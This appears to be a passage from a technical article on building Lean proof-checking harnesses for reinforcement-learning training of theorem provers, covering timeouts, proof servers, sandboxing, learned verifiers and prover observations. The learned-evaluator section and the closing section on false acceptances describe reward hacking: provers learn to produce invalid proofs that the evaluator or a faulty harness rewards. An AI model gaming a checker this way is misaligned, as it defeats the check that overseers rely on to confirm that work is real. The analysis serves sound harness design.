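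More surprisingly, limits of 10 and 15 seconds sometimes worked better than 30. Kim and Yun suggest that the shorter limits discard overly complex proofs and so teach the prover to write concise ones, which may work better on new problems. This is plausible, but their main training methods often differed by only a point or two, so chance could also explain small differences between these limits.

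Milikic and colleagues found a clearer effect in the opposite direction. They trained an 8-billion-parameter prover with GRPO on about 21,800 problems, with eight attempts at each, and compared time limits of 60 and 13 seconds. They chose 13 seconds because it cut batch scoring time from about 420 seconds to 90. The table gives the share of miniF2F's 488 validation and test problems that each model solved with one attempt and with 32.

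| Model | One attempt | 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 53.8% | 72.8% |
| After GRPO with a 60 s limit | 62.4% | 71.3% |
| After GRPO with a 13 s limit | 59.8% | 69.7% |

With one attempt, training with the longer limit raised the score by 8.6 percentage points, while the shorter limit raised it by 6.0, about 30% less. Every model had 180 seconds per proof in this evaluation, so the difference comes from what the models learned, and a longer limit at test time did not remove it.

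Each limit had only one training run, so some of the difference could be chance. Milikic and colleagues repeated another of their training methods with a second random seed, and its scores changed by 0.5 points with one attempt and 0.3 with 32. If the runs in the table vary by similar amounts, the 2.6-point gap with one attempt is probably real. The 1.6-point gap with 32 attempts is less certain, since the 32-attempt scores varied by about a point between repeated evaluations of the same model.

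Both trained models solved fewer problems with 32 attempts than the original model. Milikic and colleagues attribute this to sharpening, in which GRPO concentrates a model's probability on proofs it already tends to write. A short time limit could make sharpening worse by removing slow but correct proofs, although the experiment doesn't test this effect directly.

The two studies may disagree about short limits because their provers write proofs of different lengths. Kim and Yun's prover produced only Lean code and could write at most 1,024 tokens, while Milikic and colleagues allowed up to 30,720, enough for much longer proofs. A limit of about 15 seconds may suit the first prover but be too short for the second, so a harness builder should measure how long correct proofs take before setting the limit.

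Neither study reports which tactics caused the timeouts. Both therefore leave open whether a short limit particularly discourages `nlinarith`, `simp` or `decide`.

### How to score a timeout

A timeout is weak evidence that a proof is wrong. Milikic and colleagues examined 24,576 attempts from GRPO training, of which 870 had timed out at 60 seconds. They rechecked these with a 600-second limit, and Lean was able to accept or reject 797. Of those, 463 (58.1%) were correct, compared with 63.9% of the attempts that had finished within 60 seconds. Even if the 73 unresolved proofs were all wrong, more than half of the proofs that timed out would be correct.

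Only 3.5% of the attempts timed out, and the 463 correct proofs that lost their reward were about 3% of all known correct proofs. But slow proofs are not a random sample. Some theorems may have no proof that checks quickly, and the prover could lose every reward for those theorems.

When a proof times out, Kim and Yun give it a reward of 0 and score each of its tactics 0. A timeout therefore scores slightly better than an error, for which the tactics get negative scores. Milikic and colleagues instead score a timeout worse than an error, listing an additional penalty of 0.02 for timeouts.

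GRPO could greatly amplify that small penalty. Suppose that seven of eight attempts are wrong and the eighth times out, and that the harness subtracts the penalty before calculating the advantages. The rewards are then seven zeros and −0.02. Subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, about 0.0066, gives the timeout an advantage of about −2.65 and each wrong proof about +0.38. Training would make the prover more likely to produce the seven proofs known to be wrong and less likely to produce the one that might be right. A smaller penalty would give almost the same advantages, because the standard deviation would shrink with it.

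A simple alternative is to leave timeouts out of the group. In the four-attempt example, this leaves one correct proof and two wrong ones, with advantages of +1.41, −0.71 and −0.71. The slow proof has no effect on training, so the prover doesn't learn to avoid it. But the prover would also face no penalty for writing proofs that never finish checking, which use a lot of compute.

A harness could also retry the proof when the machine is less busy, which helps if load caused the timeout but not if the proof is always slow. Or it could use a model to predict Lean's verdict. One trained by Milikic and colleagues accepted 371 of the 463 correct proofs that had timed out. Such a model also accepts some wrong proofs, so using one gives up part of the certainty that makes Lean useful for training.

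### Whether to prefer fast proofs

If two proofs of the same theorem are correct, it is reasonable to prefer the one that checks faster. Training on faster proofs takes less compute, and library maintainers, who have to check the same proofs repeatedly, spend less time waiting. Faster proofs are also less likely to break when a library update makes a tactic slightly slower.

A timeout is a crude way to favor fast proofs. A 15-second limit, for example, gives the same reward to proofs that take 1 second and 14 seconds, but none to a proof that takes 16. On a shared machine, running time also varies with load, so the same proof may receive different rewards. And if every proof of a theorem exceeds the limit, the prover cannot learn to prove it.

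A fast proof is not always short, either. The tactic `nlinarith` multiplies known inequalities in pairs, then searches for a suitable combination. Ten inequalities give 55 products, and twenty give 210, so a one-line proof can take a long time to check. A longer proof that lists the few products it needs may be much faster to check. A time limit could therefore teach a prover to write longer and more explicit proofs, even though Kim and Yun expect it to encourage concise ones.

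A builder who wants fast proofs can reward them directly. The harness could use a generous clock limit to stop runaway tactics, give every correct proof most of the reward, and add a small bonus for using fewer heartbeats. A slow correct proof would then always get a higher reward than a wrong one. But in a group where every proof is correct, GRPO's division by the standard deviation would magnify even a tiny bonus, as it does the 0.02 penalty. The builder would have to drop that division or add the bonus after the normalization.

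## Checking thousands of proofs at once

During training, the prover writes hundreds or thousands of attempts at a time on graphics processors (GPUs), and the harness checks them on ordinary processor cores. *AXLE*, a paper on Axiom's hosted Lean service, describes the load as a burst of requests at the end of each round of attempts (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026). GRPO can't compute an advantage until it has every reward in the group, so the GPUs may have to wait for the slowest checks. In training runs by Milikic and colleagues, 64 Lean processes took about 420 seconds, or 40% of each training step, to score 1,024 proofs.

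### Loading Mathlib once

Lean has to load Mathlib before it can check a proof that uses it, and for a short proof the loading often takes longer than the check. When Xin and colleagues started a new Lean process for each of 5,000 competition proofs, the median proof took 5.14 seconds, compared with 0.75 seconds on a server that kept Mathlib loaded. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) reports an even wider gap. In its setup, imports take tens of seconds, while a process that has already loaded Mathlib responds in about 0.2 seconds.

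One remedy is to put many candidate proofs in one file. *VERITAS* (2026), a paper on a proof-search system, gives each candidate its own theorem name, runs Lean once on the whole file, and uses the positions in Lean's messages to match each error to a candidate. If the import takes five seconds and each check takes half a second, eight candidates would take 44 seconds separately but 9 seconds together. But because the candidates share one Lean run, a tactic that never finishes can delay the results for all eight.

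The other remedy is to keep Lean running between checks.

### The Kimina Lean Server

The Kimina Lean Server manages a pool of Lean REPL processes. Its developers announced it in April 2025 as the server they had used to train Kimina-Prover, a prover that writes whole proofs. A training program sends a list of Lean scripts in a single `verify` call and gets back Lean's messages and the time taken for each script.

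The server divides every script into a header, which contains the imports, and a body, which contains everything else:

```lean
-- header
import Mathlib

-- body
theorem small_x : ∃ x : Nat, 2 * x + 5 ≤ 10 := by
  exact ⟨2, by decide⟩
```

The server then looks for a free process that has already loaded this header. If it finds one, it sends only the body; otherwise it starts a new process and loads the imports. The server indexes its processes by header in an LRU ("least recently used") cache, which makes room by discarding the process that has gone unused longest. This works best if every attempt in a training run has the same header. If the prover writes its own imports and varies them, the server may have to load Mathlib again for each variation.

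Dos Santos and colleagues timed the server on 1,000 proofs from a public collection. The last column below is the total time multiplied by the number of cores and divided by the number of proofs, so it includes any time cores spent idle.

| Cores | Total time (min:s) | Core time per proof |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20:11 | 9.7 s |
| 16 | 9:57 | 9.6 s |
| 32 | 5:54 | 11.3 s |
| 60 | 3:51 | 13.9 s |

Going from 8 to 16 cores halved the total time, but adding more cores helped less, and the server was only 5.2 times as fast on 60 cores as on 8. In a separate test on a ten-core laptop, import caching cut the time for 100 proofs by 29%, from 8 minutes 14 seconds to 5 minutes 50 seconds.

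### How long a batch takes

When Milikic and colleagues ran the Kimina server with 64 processes on 10,000 proofs from another collection, it averaged 0.164 seconds of elapsed time per proof. Suppose a training step makes eight attempts at each of 512 theorems, or 4,096 attempts in all. At that rate, checking them takes:

$$4096 \times 0.164 \approx 672 \text{ seconds}$$

But those proofs came from a published collection, and a training batch may contain many more attempts that never finish. If 5% of the attempts also run to a 60-second timeout, they add:

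$$\frac{0.05 \times 4096 \times 60}{64} = 192 \text{ seconds}$$

One attempt in twenty therefore takes up more than a fifth of the 864 seconds. This tempts builders to shorten the timeout, but a short limit also rejects correct proofs that are slow to check.

The estimate may be optimistic for a prover that writes long proofs. In the training runs of Milikic and colleagues, batches averaged 0.41 seconds per attempt, and at that rate the 4,096 attempts would take 28 minutes. The estimate also assumes that all 64 processes stay busy until the end. If a 60-second check starts last, the other 63 may sit idle while it runs.

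### Reuse against isolation

When one process checks many attempts in turn, an attempt can affect the ones after it. The REPL's numbered environments keep one attempt's definitions out of the next, but the attempts still share the process's memory and any data that Lean code keeps outside the environment. Xin and colleagues warn that shared processes risk leaking state and spreading crashes from one request to another. During training, an attempt that used up the memory could crash the process just as it began to check the next proof. If the harness scored crashes as failures, the prover would lose the reward for a correct proof.

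AXLE instead runs each request in its own sandboxed process. The candidate proof has no network access and can't write to the file system, and any options it sets or memory it uses are cleared when the process ends. AXLE still keeps Mathlib preloaded, so it doesn't have to import the library for every request.

Xin and colleagues measured the overhead of this isolation by running AXLE, the Kimina server and plain Lean on the same 5,000 proofs, with eight requests at a time on an eight-core machine.

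| System | Median time per proof | 90th percentile | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AXLE | 1.05 s | 5.96 s | 2,389 s |
| Kimina Lean Server | 0.75 s | 6.38 s | 2,351 s |
| New Lean process for each proof | 5.14 s | 9.81 s | 4,873 s |

AXLE's median time was 0.3 seconds higher than Kimina's, but its total time was only 1.6% longer because slow proofs took up most of the time on both systems. The total matters more for training, since the next update has to wait for the whole batch. AXLE's developers ran this comparison themselves, and it leaves out the network and queueing delays that users of the hosted service would face.

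All three systems gave the same result on every proof: 4,708 passed, 287 failed and 5 timed out. This agreement doesn't show that isolation is unnecessary, because the proofs came from a published collection, most were valid, and nobody had trained a prover against the server checking them. A prover under training writes much stranger text, and if a leak ever caused a wrong proof to be rewarded, training would reinforce whatever had caused it. An extra 1.6% seems worth accepting to rule that out.

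AXLE doesn't support interactive proof sessions, so it suits whole-proof mode better than tactic search. It adds machines when heavy load persists but queues short bursts. Training produces short bursts, so a run may spend part of each burst waiting unless the machines are already running.

The number of cores limits throughput on a single machine. On the eight-core machine, AXLE's throughput rose almost in proportion to the number of simultaneous requests, from one to eight, reaching 2.09 proofs per second. With sixteen requests, throughput was still 2.09, and the median wait had grown from 1.05 to 4.68 seconds.

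### Predicting Lean's verdict

Milikic and colleagues reduce the wait by using the otherwise idle GPUs to predict whether Lean will accept a program. They trained their models on 4.84 million programs that Lean had already checked, 44.8% of which were valid.

The main evaluator has two stages. First, an 8-billion-parameter model reads the program and outputs true or false. If it rates the proof as more likely valid than not, a 4-billion-parameter model copies the program, inserting the goals and error messages it predicts Lean will produce. The evaluator accepts the proof only if the second model reaches the end without predicting an error. On 68,932 attempts from three public provers, the evaluator agreed with Lean 87.8% of the time. It accepted 97.4% of the valid proofs and, by calculation from these figures, about 19% of the invalid ones.

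On one H100 GPU, the evaluator processed 3.48 attempts per second, 4.2 times as many as a pool of 64 Lean processes. The two ran on different hardware, and unlike Lean's exact verdicts, the evaluator's are guesses.

While Lean checks the batch, eight GPUs unload the prover and run the evaluator, which takes about 90 seconds. The training system then keeps the verdicts Lean has returned, about 43% of the batch, cancels the remaining checks, and uses the evaluator's predictions in their place. Each training step takes about 720 seconds instead of 1,050, or 31% less time.

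The table gives the share of miniF2F's 488 problems that the prover solved after training with different sources of reward. Only Lean checked the final proofs.

| Source of reward | One attempt | 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 53.8% | 72.8% |
| Lean only, 60 s limit | 62.4% | 71.3% |
| Lean and two-stage evaluator | 62.2% | 72.4% |
| Same, with a second random seed | 62.7% | 72.1% |
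| Two-stage evaluator only | 59.0% | 70.7% |
| Lean and the 8-billion-parameter model | 57.6% | 70.3% |
| Lean and a small classifier | 48.4% | 63.1% |

Training on a mix of Lean's verdicts and predicted verdicts worked about as well as waiting for Lean to check every proof. Training on predictions alone worked less well, and when those predictions came from the small classifier, the prover ended up weaker than before training.

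A prover can also learn to write wrong proofs that the evaluator accepts. Between training steps 25 and 250, the share of invalid attempts that the two-stage evaluator accepted rose from 17.8% to 28.9%. For the small classifier, it rose from 87.6% to 99.6%, so almost any invalid attempt would have earned a reward whenever Lean timed out.

The system has some safeguards. If Lean's verdict arrives in time, it always overrides the prediction, and an attempt that contains no code or uses a forbidden construct such as `sorry` never gets a predicted reward. But the evaluator stays fixed throughout training, and the system never corrects a reward after the 90 seconds. Milikic and colleagues suggest retraining the evaluator between training cycles on the verdicts Lean has returned, but they haven't tested this.

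Predicted rewards are least reliable on hard theorems. If a fraction *π* of the attempts are valid, and the evaluator accepts a fraction *a* of the valid ones and *b* of the invalid ones, the chance that an accepted proof is valid is:

$$\frac{\pi a}{\pi a + (1-\pi)b}$$

In these experiments, the predictor accepted 85.1% of the prover's valid attempts (*a*) and 11.6% of its invalid ones (*b*). Because 63.9% of all attempts were valid, about 93% of the accepted proofs would be valid. On a theorem where only 5% of attempts are valid, the same rates would make only 28% of accepted proofs valid, so most of the predicted rewards would go to wrong proofs. Lean would correct some of these rewards as its checks finished, but wrong proofs that are slow to check would keep theirs.

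Training the three models the study compared also took about 740 GPU-hours upfront. Using predictions reduced one epoch of GRPO from about 400 GPU-hours with Lean alone to about 270, so it would take about six epochs to make up for the training, not counting the work of collecting the data.

### Processor budgets and rare proofs

Whether these methods are worthwhile depends on how many processor cores a project has. According to Milikic and colleagues, *Kimina-Prover Preview* (2025) reports using 640 cores to check proofs during reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 used thousands for its tree search. Cao and colleagues used a 96-core machine for DSP+, which needs no training, and allowed each search and its checks up to 2,400 seconds. Milikic and colleagues had 64 Lean processes on a shared university cluster and acknowledge that systems with many more processors may gain less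 from a learned evaluator.

They also found that going from 32 to 64 processes raised throughput by only 15%, and going to 96 added less than 1%. They suggest that the slowest checks set the batch time. That can't fully explain their training runs, where each check had a 60-second limit but a batch took 420 seconds. The processes may also have been competing for the same cores and memory, in which case adding machines would still help.

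A project that can check more proofs can afford more attempts at each theorem, and this affects which proofs the prover ever gets a reward for. If each attempt has a probability *p* of producing a correct proof, the chance that at least one of *G* attempts succeeds is:

$$1-(1-p)^G$$

If a prover finds a proof once in a hundred attempts on average, its chance of finding it at least once is 7.7% with eight attempts and 47% with 64. GRPO also gives a rare success more weight in a larger group. A single correct proof among *G* attempts gets an advantage of √(*G* − 1), which is 2.65 in a group of eight and 7.94 in a group of 64.

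But with a fixed budget of checks, larger groups cover fewer theorems. A budget of 4,096 checks covers 512 theorems with eight attempts each, or 64 theorems with 64 attempts each. If *p* is 1% for all of them, both plans produce about 41 correct proofs on average, but the first proves about 39 different theorems and the second about 30. To find more rare proofs overall, the project has to write and check more attempts, or improve the prover.

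Kimina-Prover's test results give a rough idea of how many theorems a model can prove only rarely. *Towards Large Formal Reasoning Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) reports that it solved 52.94% of miniF2F's test problems with one attempt, 68.85% with 32, and 80.74% with 8,192. Going from 32 attempts to 8,192 added 29 of the 244 problems. At 0.164 seconds per check with 64 processes, checking 32 attempts at every problem would take about 21 minutes, while checking 8,192 would take nearly four days. Few training runs could make that many attempts at each theorem.

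Some training methods make early failures harder to recover from. NanoProof, for example, samples theorems less often if they stay unproved. Milikic and colleagues trained only on problems with a measured success rate above zero, so they never trained on a theorem if the initial sample happened to contain no proof of it.

A learned evaluator can help without awarding rewards by choosing which attempts Lean checks first. Milikic and colleagues tested this on ProofNet, with about 27 attempts per problem. Among problems with at least one valid attempt, checking one attempt at random found a valid proof 47.9% of the time, while checking the evaluator's first choice found one 57.2% of the time. With eight checks per problem, the gap narrowed to less than two percentage points, with 87.7% for random choice and 89.6% for the evaluator.

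## What the prover is allowed to see

After Lean checks an attempt, the harness determines how much of the result the prover sees. A single pass/fail bit is enough to compute a reward. A prover that has to choose its next tactic or repair a failed proof can use much more information, but longer observations use more tokens, and the prover may come to depend on their exact format.

### Seven ways to observe one failed proof

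The table lists what a harness could show the prover after the earlier failed attempt at the theorem about 2x + 5 ≤ 10, which applied `Exists.intro`, chose 3 and then called `decide`.

| Observation | Contents for this attempt |
|---|---|
| Verdict | 0 |
| Error text with position | Line 4: the proposition `2 * 3 + 5 ≤ 10` is false |
| Printed goals | `⊢ 2 * 3 + 5 ≤ 10`, after the second tactic |
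| Expression tree | `Exists.intro` applied to 3 and an unfilled hole, with every type and hidden argument |
| Infotree | Each tactic, with the goals before and after it |
| Available lemmas | `Exists.intro`, `Nat.le_trans` and the rest of the loaded library, or a selection from it |
| Source file | Imports, open namespaces, and the definitions and theorems above this one |

Unlike the verdict alone, the error text distinguishes this attempt from one with a missing bracket. It contains the false inequality, so a prover could work out that 3 was too large. The printed goal contains the same inequality one step earlier, before the prover has tried to prove it.

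Lean's infotree records the elaboration of the whole proof. The server that Dos Santos and colleagues built returns it only on request. In their proof about three numbers with abc = 1, one infotree entry shows that `rw [h]` changed the goal from abc ≠ 0 to 1 ≠ 0, which `norm_num` then proved.

A harness can also use information that it never shows the prover. Kim and Yun use such information to score tactics, so their prover needs no special input at test time. A prover trained to read goals still needs a harness that supplies them in the format used in training.

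Software can work with a proof's structure directly. *Gödel's Poetry* (Davis, 2025) extended the Kimina Lean Server to return a proof's syntax tree, which records how the text divides into commands, tactics and terms. A program searches the tree for every `have` whose proof is `sorry` and turns each one into a new theorem for the prover. The expression tree contains more, because it represents the terms Lean built from the text, including arguments the author never wrote. Some earlier provers used neural networks that read the structure of expressions, but Yang and colleagues note that language models treat expressions as plain strings.

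### What printing hides

Lean prints goals for people, so it leaves out details that a reader can usually infer. Suppose a prover sees this state:

```
n : ℕ
h : 2 ∣ n
⊢ ↑n / 2 * 2 = ↑n
```

The arrow marks a coercion, an automatic conversion from one type to another. It shows that Lean has converted the natural number n, but not the new type. If the new type is the integers, division rounds down, so the equation holds only because 2 divides n. The tactic `omega` proves it, while `ring`, a tactic for algebraic identities, fails. If the new type is the rational numbers, the equation holds for every n and `ring` proves it, while `omega` fails because it handles only integers and natural numbers.

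Goals from two files can also look identical but refer to different definitions, because Lean shortens names inside their namespace. For example, it displays `Graph.size` as `size` inside the `Graph` namespace and `Tree.size` as `size` inside `Tree`.

Lean can print the hidden parts if the harness sets the option `pp.explicit`. With the long names of some arguments shortened to `inst`, the integer version of `↑n / 2` becomes:

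```
@HDiv.hDiv ℤ ℤ ℤ inst (@Nat.cast ℤ inst n) (@OfNat.ofNat ℤ 2 inst)
```

The expansion takes 66 characters instead of 6, and the real output is longer still. The token count depends on the model, but expansions this long would quickly fill the prover's input on a goal with twenty hypotheses. A shorter alternative is to print only the type of each coercion. The goal then reads `(↑n : ℤ) / 2 * 2 = (↑n : ℤ)`, which takes 27 characters instead of 15 and removes the ambiguity.

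Reinforcement-learning researchers call a problem partially observable when the policy sees only part of the state. Let *o*(*s*) be the printed text of state *s*. A prover that sees only this text chooses a tactic *a* with probability π(*a* | *o*(*s*)), so if two states print alike, it must treat them alike:

$$o(s_1)=o(s_2)\;\Rightarrow\;\pi(a\mid o(s_1))=\pi(a\mid o(s_2))$$

Suppose the integer and rational versions come up equally often, and the prover chooses `omega` with probability *p* and `ring` otherwise. Its chance of success on one try is ½*p* + ½(1 − *p*), which is ½ for any *p*. Training can't improve on this by adjusting *p*, because rewarding `omega` on the integer version also makes it more likely on the rational version. But Lean rejects the wrong tactic, so the prover can recover on a second try, or learn to write `first | omega | ring`, which runs `ring` only if `omega`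 fails.

A harness can often resolve the ambiguity by showing the theorem's source text next to the current goals, because its author had to write `(n : ℤ)` or `(n : ℚ)` somewhere. The prompt in *Learning to Plan by Looking Back* (2026) comes close to this by giving the prover the initial state, a proof idea at two levels of detail, and the current state, which is the only part that changes during the search. But if Lean prints both states in its usual format, the arrow is equally ambiguous in both.

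Printed goals also omit the metavariables that earlier tactics have filled, but this matters little for choosing a tactic, because the open goals already contain the filled values.

### Error messages written for people

Lean's developers wrote its error messages for people working in an editor. A "type mismatch" message gives the type of an expression and the type that Lean expected. An "unsolved goals" message lists what remains to be proved. Messages can also contain library search results, because tactics such as `apply?` report lemmas that might apply to the goal.

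Li, Tian and Wang (2026), in *Compile to Compress*, studied how provers use these messages. After masking variable names and other details, they found that a few kinds of message accounted for most failures. On miniF2F, three kinds made up 52% of one Kimina prover's errors: `linarith` finding no contradiction, unknown identifiers, and unsolved goals. They describe Lean as compressing a huge variety of wrong proofs into a small set of failure types. This loses some information, but a prover can learn a repair on one theorem and use it on another.

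The 32-billion-parameter Goedel-Prover-V2 was then trained to repair its own failed proofs. The table shows how often the trained prover fixed some of its common errors on miniF2F problems that the original model had not solved in 64 attempts.

| Message | What it reveals | Share of errors | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolved goals | The goals still open | 23.83% | 0.34% |
| `linarith` failed | The tactic found no contradiction | 19.79% | 0.07% |
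| `omega` failed | The tactic could not prove the goal | 10.92% | 0.12% |
| Unknown identifier | The name Lean could not find | 1.93% | 1.38% |
| Type mismatch | The actual and expected types | 1.65% | 0.81% |
| Failed to synthesize | The fact Lean could not infer | 1.32% | 4.04% |

The prover fixed errors more often when the message identified a specific fault, such as a missing name. It almost never fixed a failed `linarith` call, although the message for that failure was the most common one in its training data. The difference may be due more to the faults than to the messages. A wrong name usually needs a small correction, whereas `linarith` may have failed because the whole approach was wrong.

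The position given in an error message can also mislead. In *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026) broke correct proofs with small changes, such as replacing a lemma with a similar one. They note that the error may appear far from the change that caused it.

A prover trained on error messages also learns their wording. Li and colleagues built their repair data with Lean 4.15.0, while Wang and colleagues used Lean 4.22.0-rc4 for both training and testing. If a later version reworded "failed to synthesize", a person would barely notice, but a prover might no longer connect the message with the repairs it had learned. A harness could translate every version's messages into the same fixed wording, though someone would have to maintain the translation.

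Kripner and colleagues argue that hiding the goals also ties a prover to a particular version of Lean. Without them, the prover has to predict what each tactic does, so it may need retraining whenever an update changes a tactic's behaviour. A prover that is shown the goals gets the new result directly from Lean. This is a good argument for showing them, but the prover still depends on Lean's printing format and the names in its library.

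Including Lean's messages makes the prover's input longer but can shorten its output. On miniF2F, the original Goedel-Prover-V2 averaged 271 input tokens and 6,267 output tokens per attempt. The repair-trained version, whose input often included a failed proof with Lean's messages, averaged 2,800 input tokens and 3,539 output tokens. The totals are similar, but generating a token costs much more than processing an input token, so Li and colleagues report a lower overall cost. Part of the saving may come from the shorter style of reasoning in the training data.

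### Visible lemmas: LeanDojo's retrieval experiment

A prover can use a lemma only if it learned the lemma's name in training or the harness supplies it. Yang and colleagues give the example of proving that the greatest common divisor of n and n is n. The human proof uses `mod_self`, which states that n leaves no remainder when divided by itself. The name doesn't appear in the goal, so a prover that is given only the goal must have memorized the name to write this proof.

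In 2023, they tested whether showing lemmas helps. Their prover, ReProver, is a small language model with 299 million parameters. One network turns the goal and every premise into lists of numbers, or vectors, and training brings the vectors of a goal and the premises it needs closer together. For a goal *s* and a premise *p*, the system measures closeness by the cosine of the angle between their vectors *f*(*s*) and *f*(*p*):

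$$\frac{f(s)\cdot f(p)}{\lVert f(s)\rVert\,\lVert f(p)\rVert}$$

The system retrieves the 100 closest premises and adds them to the goal, cutting the text off at a fixed length. A second network then writes the next tactic.

LeanDojo's tracing shows which premises a theorem may use, namely those defined earlier in the same file and those in imported files. Searching only these premises reduces the average number of candidates from 130,262 to 33,160 and improves retrieval. On a random split of the data, the ten closest premises included 38.4% of those the human proofs used, compared with 36.2% when the system searched the whole library.

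Yang and colleagues compared ReProver with a version trained without retrieval. Each prover had one attempt of up to ten minutes at each of 2,000 test theorems. Mathlib often contains neighbouring theorems with nearly identical proofs, so a random split into training and test sets lets a prover succeed by copying. Yang and colleagues therefore also used a harder split, in which every test proof used at least one premise that no training proof had used.

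| Prover | Random split | Unseen premises |
|---|---|---|
| `tidy`, a tactic without machine learning | 23.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-4, without extra training | 29.0% | 7.4% |
| ReProver without retrieval | 47.6% | 23.2% |
| ReProver with retrieval | 51.2% | 26.3% |

Retrieval helped the prover prove about 72 more theorems on the random split and 62 more on the harder one, relative gains of 8% and 13% over the version without retrieval. The larger relative gain on the harder split fits the idea that memory helps less when the lemma is new. The experiment probably understates the value of seeing the right lemma, because the retriever often missed it. On the harder split, the ten closest premises included only 27.6% of the premises used in the human proofs.

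The result is old for this field. It used Lean 3 and a very small model, and a larger model can memorize much more of Mathlib, but recent provers still use names that don't exist. In Li and colleagues' study, messages about an unknown identifier or constant made up 24% of the Kimina prover's errors and 21% of Goedel-Prover-V2's on ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics. Some of these names belonged to local variables rather than lemmas, but the figures suggest that the provers' memory is still unreliable.

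Newer systems also retrieve lemmas. *REAL-Prover* (2025) writes one tactic at a time with help from the search tool LeanSearch-PS. Davis uses retrieval to outline proofs. When a direct proof fails, a language model describes theorems that might help, and the system searches a database for them and gives the results to the model that writes the outline. The idea comes from Hilbert, a system that reached 99.2% on miniF2F, but that score doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval.

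Competition benchmarks may understate how much context matters. Their theorems usually need only Mathlib, which was in the prover's training data. In a working Lean project, a proof may depend on a definition in the same file that was written after the prover was trained, and the prover can't use that definition unless the file is included in its input.

### Tests of goals and error text

Kripner and colleagues ran the clearest test of whether seeing the current goals helps a prover. They had Llemma-7B, a 2023 language model for mathematics, write proofs one tactic at a time without further training. Each problem got ten attempts of up to 25 tactics, with no backtracking. The model solved 18.4% of miniF2F's test problems when it could see the current goals, and 5.3% when it saw only the proof so far. These are averages over five runs with standard deviations below one percentage point, so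 chance can't explain the gap.

The same model solved 9.6% when it wrote whole proofs, so writing one tactic at a time lowered its score unless it was also given the goals. The result supports tactic mode only if the harness returns the goals and the prover takes them as input.

This is a test-time effect in one fairly weak model. A stronger model may be better at working out the goals, and training could teach a prover to prove theorems without seeing them. Some of the gain may also come from error feedback, if the model could retry after Lean rejected a tactic in the attempts with visible goals.

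The evidence on error text is less direct. Li and colleagues trained two versions of a Kimina prover, one with each error message inserted at the line it refers to and one with all the messages at the end. Each version then got one attempt and one repair on each of 477 miniF2F problems, while the original model got two independent attempts and saw no messages.

| Presentation | After one pass through the training data | After two passes |
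|---|---|---|
| Messages inserted at the failing line | 279 solved | 284 solved |
| Messages at the end | 272 solved | 246 solved |
| No messages, two independent attempts | 277 solved (no extra training) | |

The two versions used the same messages but placed them differently, and their results differed by 38 problems after two passes. But inserted messages beat two fresh attempts by only seven problems, which could easily be chance. Results fell sharply when the messages came at the end, which suggests that something went wrong in the second pass, so the 38-problem gap may exaggerate the effect of placement.

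Training on repairs helped much more on harder problems with more attempts. On PutnamBench, with a budget of 256 attempts per problem, Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 41 problems. Extra training on correct proofs raised this to 44, while training on a mixture of repairs and correct proofs raised it to 104, even though the mixture contained about half as many examples. The repair-trained prover was given its failed proofs as well as Lean's messages, and it had been trained on explanations written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gain therefore reflects learning to repair as a whole, and error text is only one part of that.

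Other reported gains have the same limitation. Davis cites miniF2F scores for Goedel-Prover-V2 of 88.1% with 32 attempts and 90.4% when it could also correct its proofs using Lean's messages, but the corrections gave it extra chances to write a proof. Tan trained a model over several rounds of feedback to write verified programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. The model's success rate rose from 9.7% to 31.1%, but the baseline was the model before training rather than a model trained without feedback.

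A harness can also show the prover its past attempts. *Simplifying Formal Proof-Generating Models with ChatGPT and Basic Searching Techniques* (2025) describes a prover that restarts from the original theorem after each failure, so it often reaches the same proof state again. The harness lists the tactics that have already failed in that state, which steers the prover towards new ones. According to the paper, this list raised the pass rate.

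Wang and colleagues went furthest in changing the form of the feedback. They trained models on about 250,000 broken proofs, each with its error message, failing line and local goals. The smallest model, with 4 billion parameters, repaired 27.4% of unseen broken proofs after training, up from 1.1%. It also learned to explain each error in ordinary language. When they gave these explanations to a separate model, DeepSeek, it repaired 29% of the proofs, compared with 4% when the explanations came from the untrained model. But the training explanations for swapped lemmas named the correct lemma to use instead, so DeepSeek may have benefited from being given the answer as well as from a clearer account of the error.

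## When a harness wrongly rejects or accepts a proof

A harness can score a correct proof as a failure (a false rejection) or a wrong proof as a success (a false acceptance). During training, a false acceptance is usually worse because the prover can learn to cause it.

### What each error does to training

Suppose a harness rejects correct proofs with probability *α* and accepts wrong ones with probability *β*. A correct proof then earns an average reward of 1 − *α* and a wrong one earns *β*, so the gap between them is:

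$$(1-\alpha)-\beta$$

Random errors narrow this gap but don't reverse it unless *α* and *β* add up to more than 1. Suppose a prover finds a correct proof of some theorem once in 20 attempts and makes eight attempts per round. With a perfect harness, it has a 34% chance of earning at least one reward in a round. If the harness rejects 21% of correct proofs at random, the chance falls to 28%. The prover learns more slowly, but about 27% more attempts would make up the difference.

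The same number of false rejections does more harm if they all fall on one kind of theorem. For those theorems *α* is 1, the gap is zero, and extra attempts don't help. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025) trains a prover with GRPO, using groups of 32 attempts and a negative reward for failed proofs. If a harness rejected all 32 attempts, including several correct proofs, each would get the same penalty, so every advantage would be zero and the prover would learn nothing from that theorem.

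Most false acceptances come from a fault in the software, so the same trick works every time. Random ones would do limited harm too. Suppose a prover makes eight attempts at a theorem it can't prove, and one of them exploits such a fault. The exploit gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a rare correct proof would get, and the seven failures each get −0.38. If the other seven attempts had been correct, all eight would have earned the same reward, and the exploit's advantage would have been zero. GRPO therefore reinforces an exploit most strongly on the theorems that the prover can't yet prove.

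An exploit can also work on many theorems, which a real proof seldom does. If an exploit works on every theorem and the prover produces it once in 1,000 attempts, then eight attempts at each of 4,000 theorems it can't prove will earn it about 32 false rewards in one pass. Each of those rewards makes the exploit more likely on the next pass. False rejections don't reinforce themselves this way, because the prover gets no reward for causing them.

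### Correct proofs that lean-gym rejected

Yang and colleagues measured false rejections by replaying proofs that Lean had already accepted. They used LeanDojo to extract the tactic proofs from a version of Mathlib for Lean 3, then ran each one in both lean-gym and LeanDojo. Lean-gym failed on 21.1% of them and LeanDojo on 1.4%. Every proof that failed in LeanDojo also failed in lean-gym.

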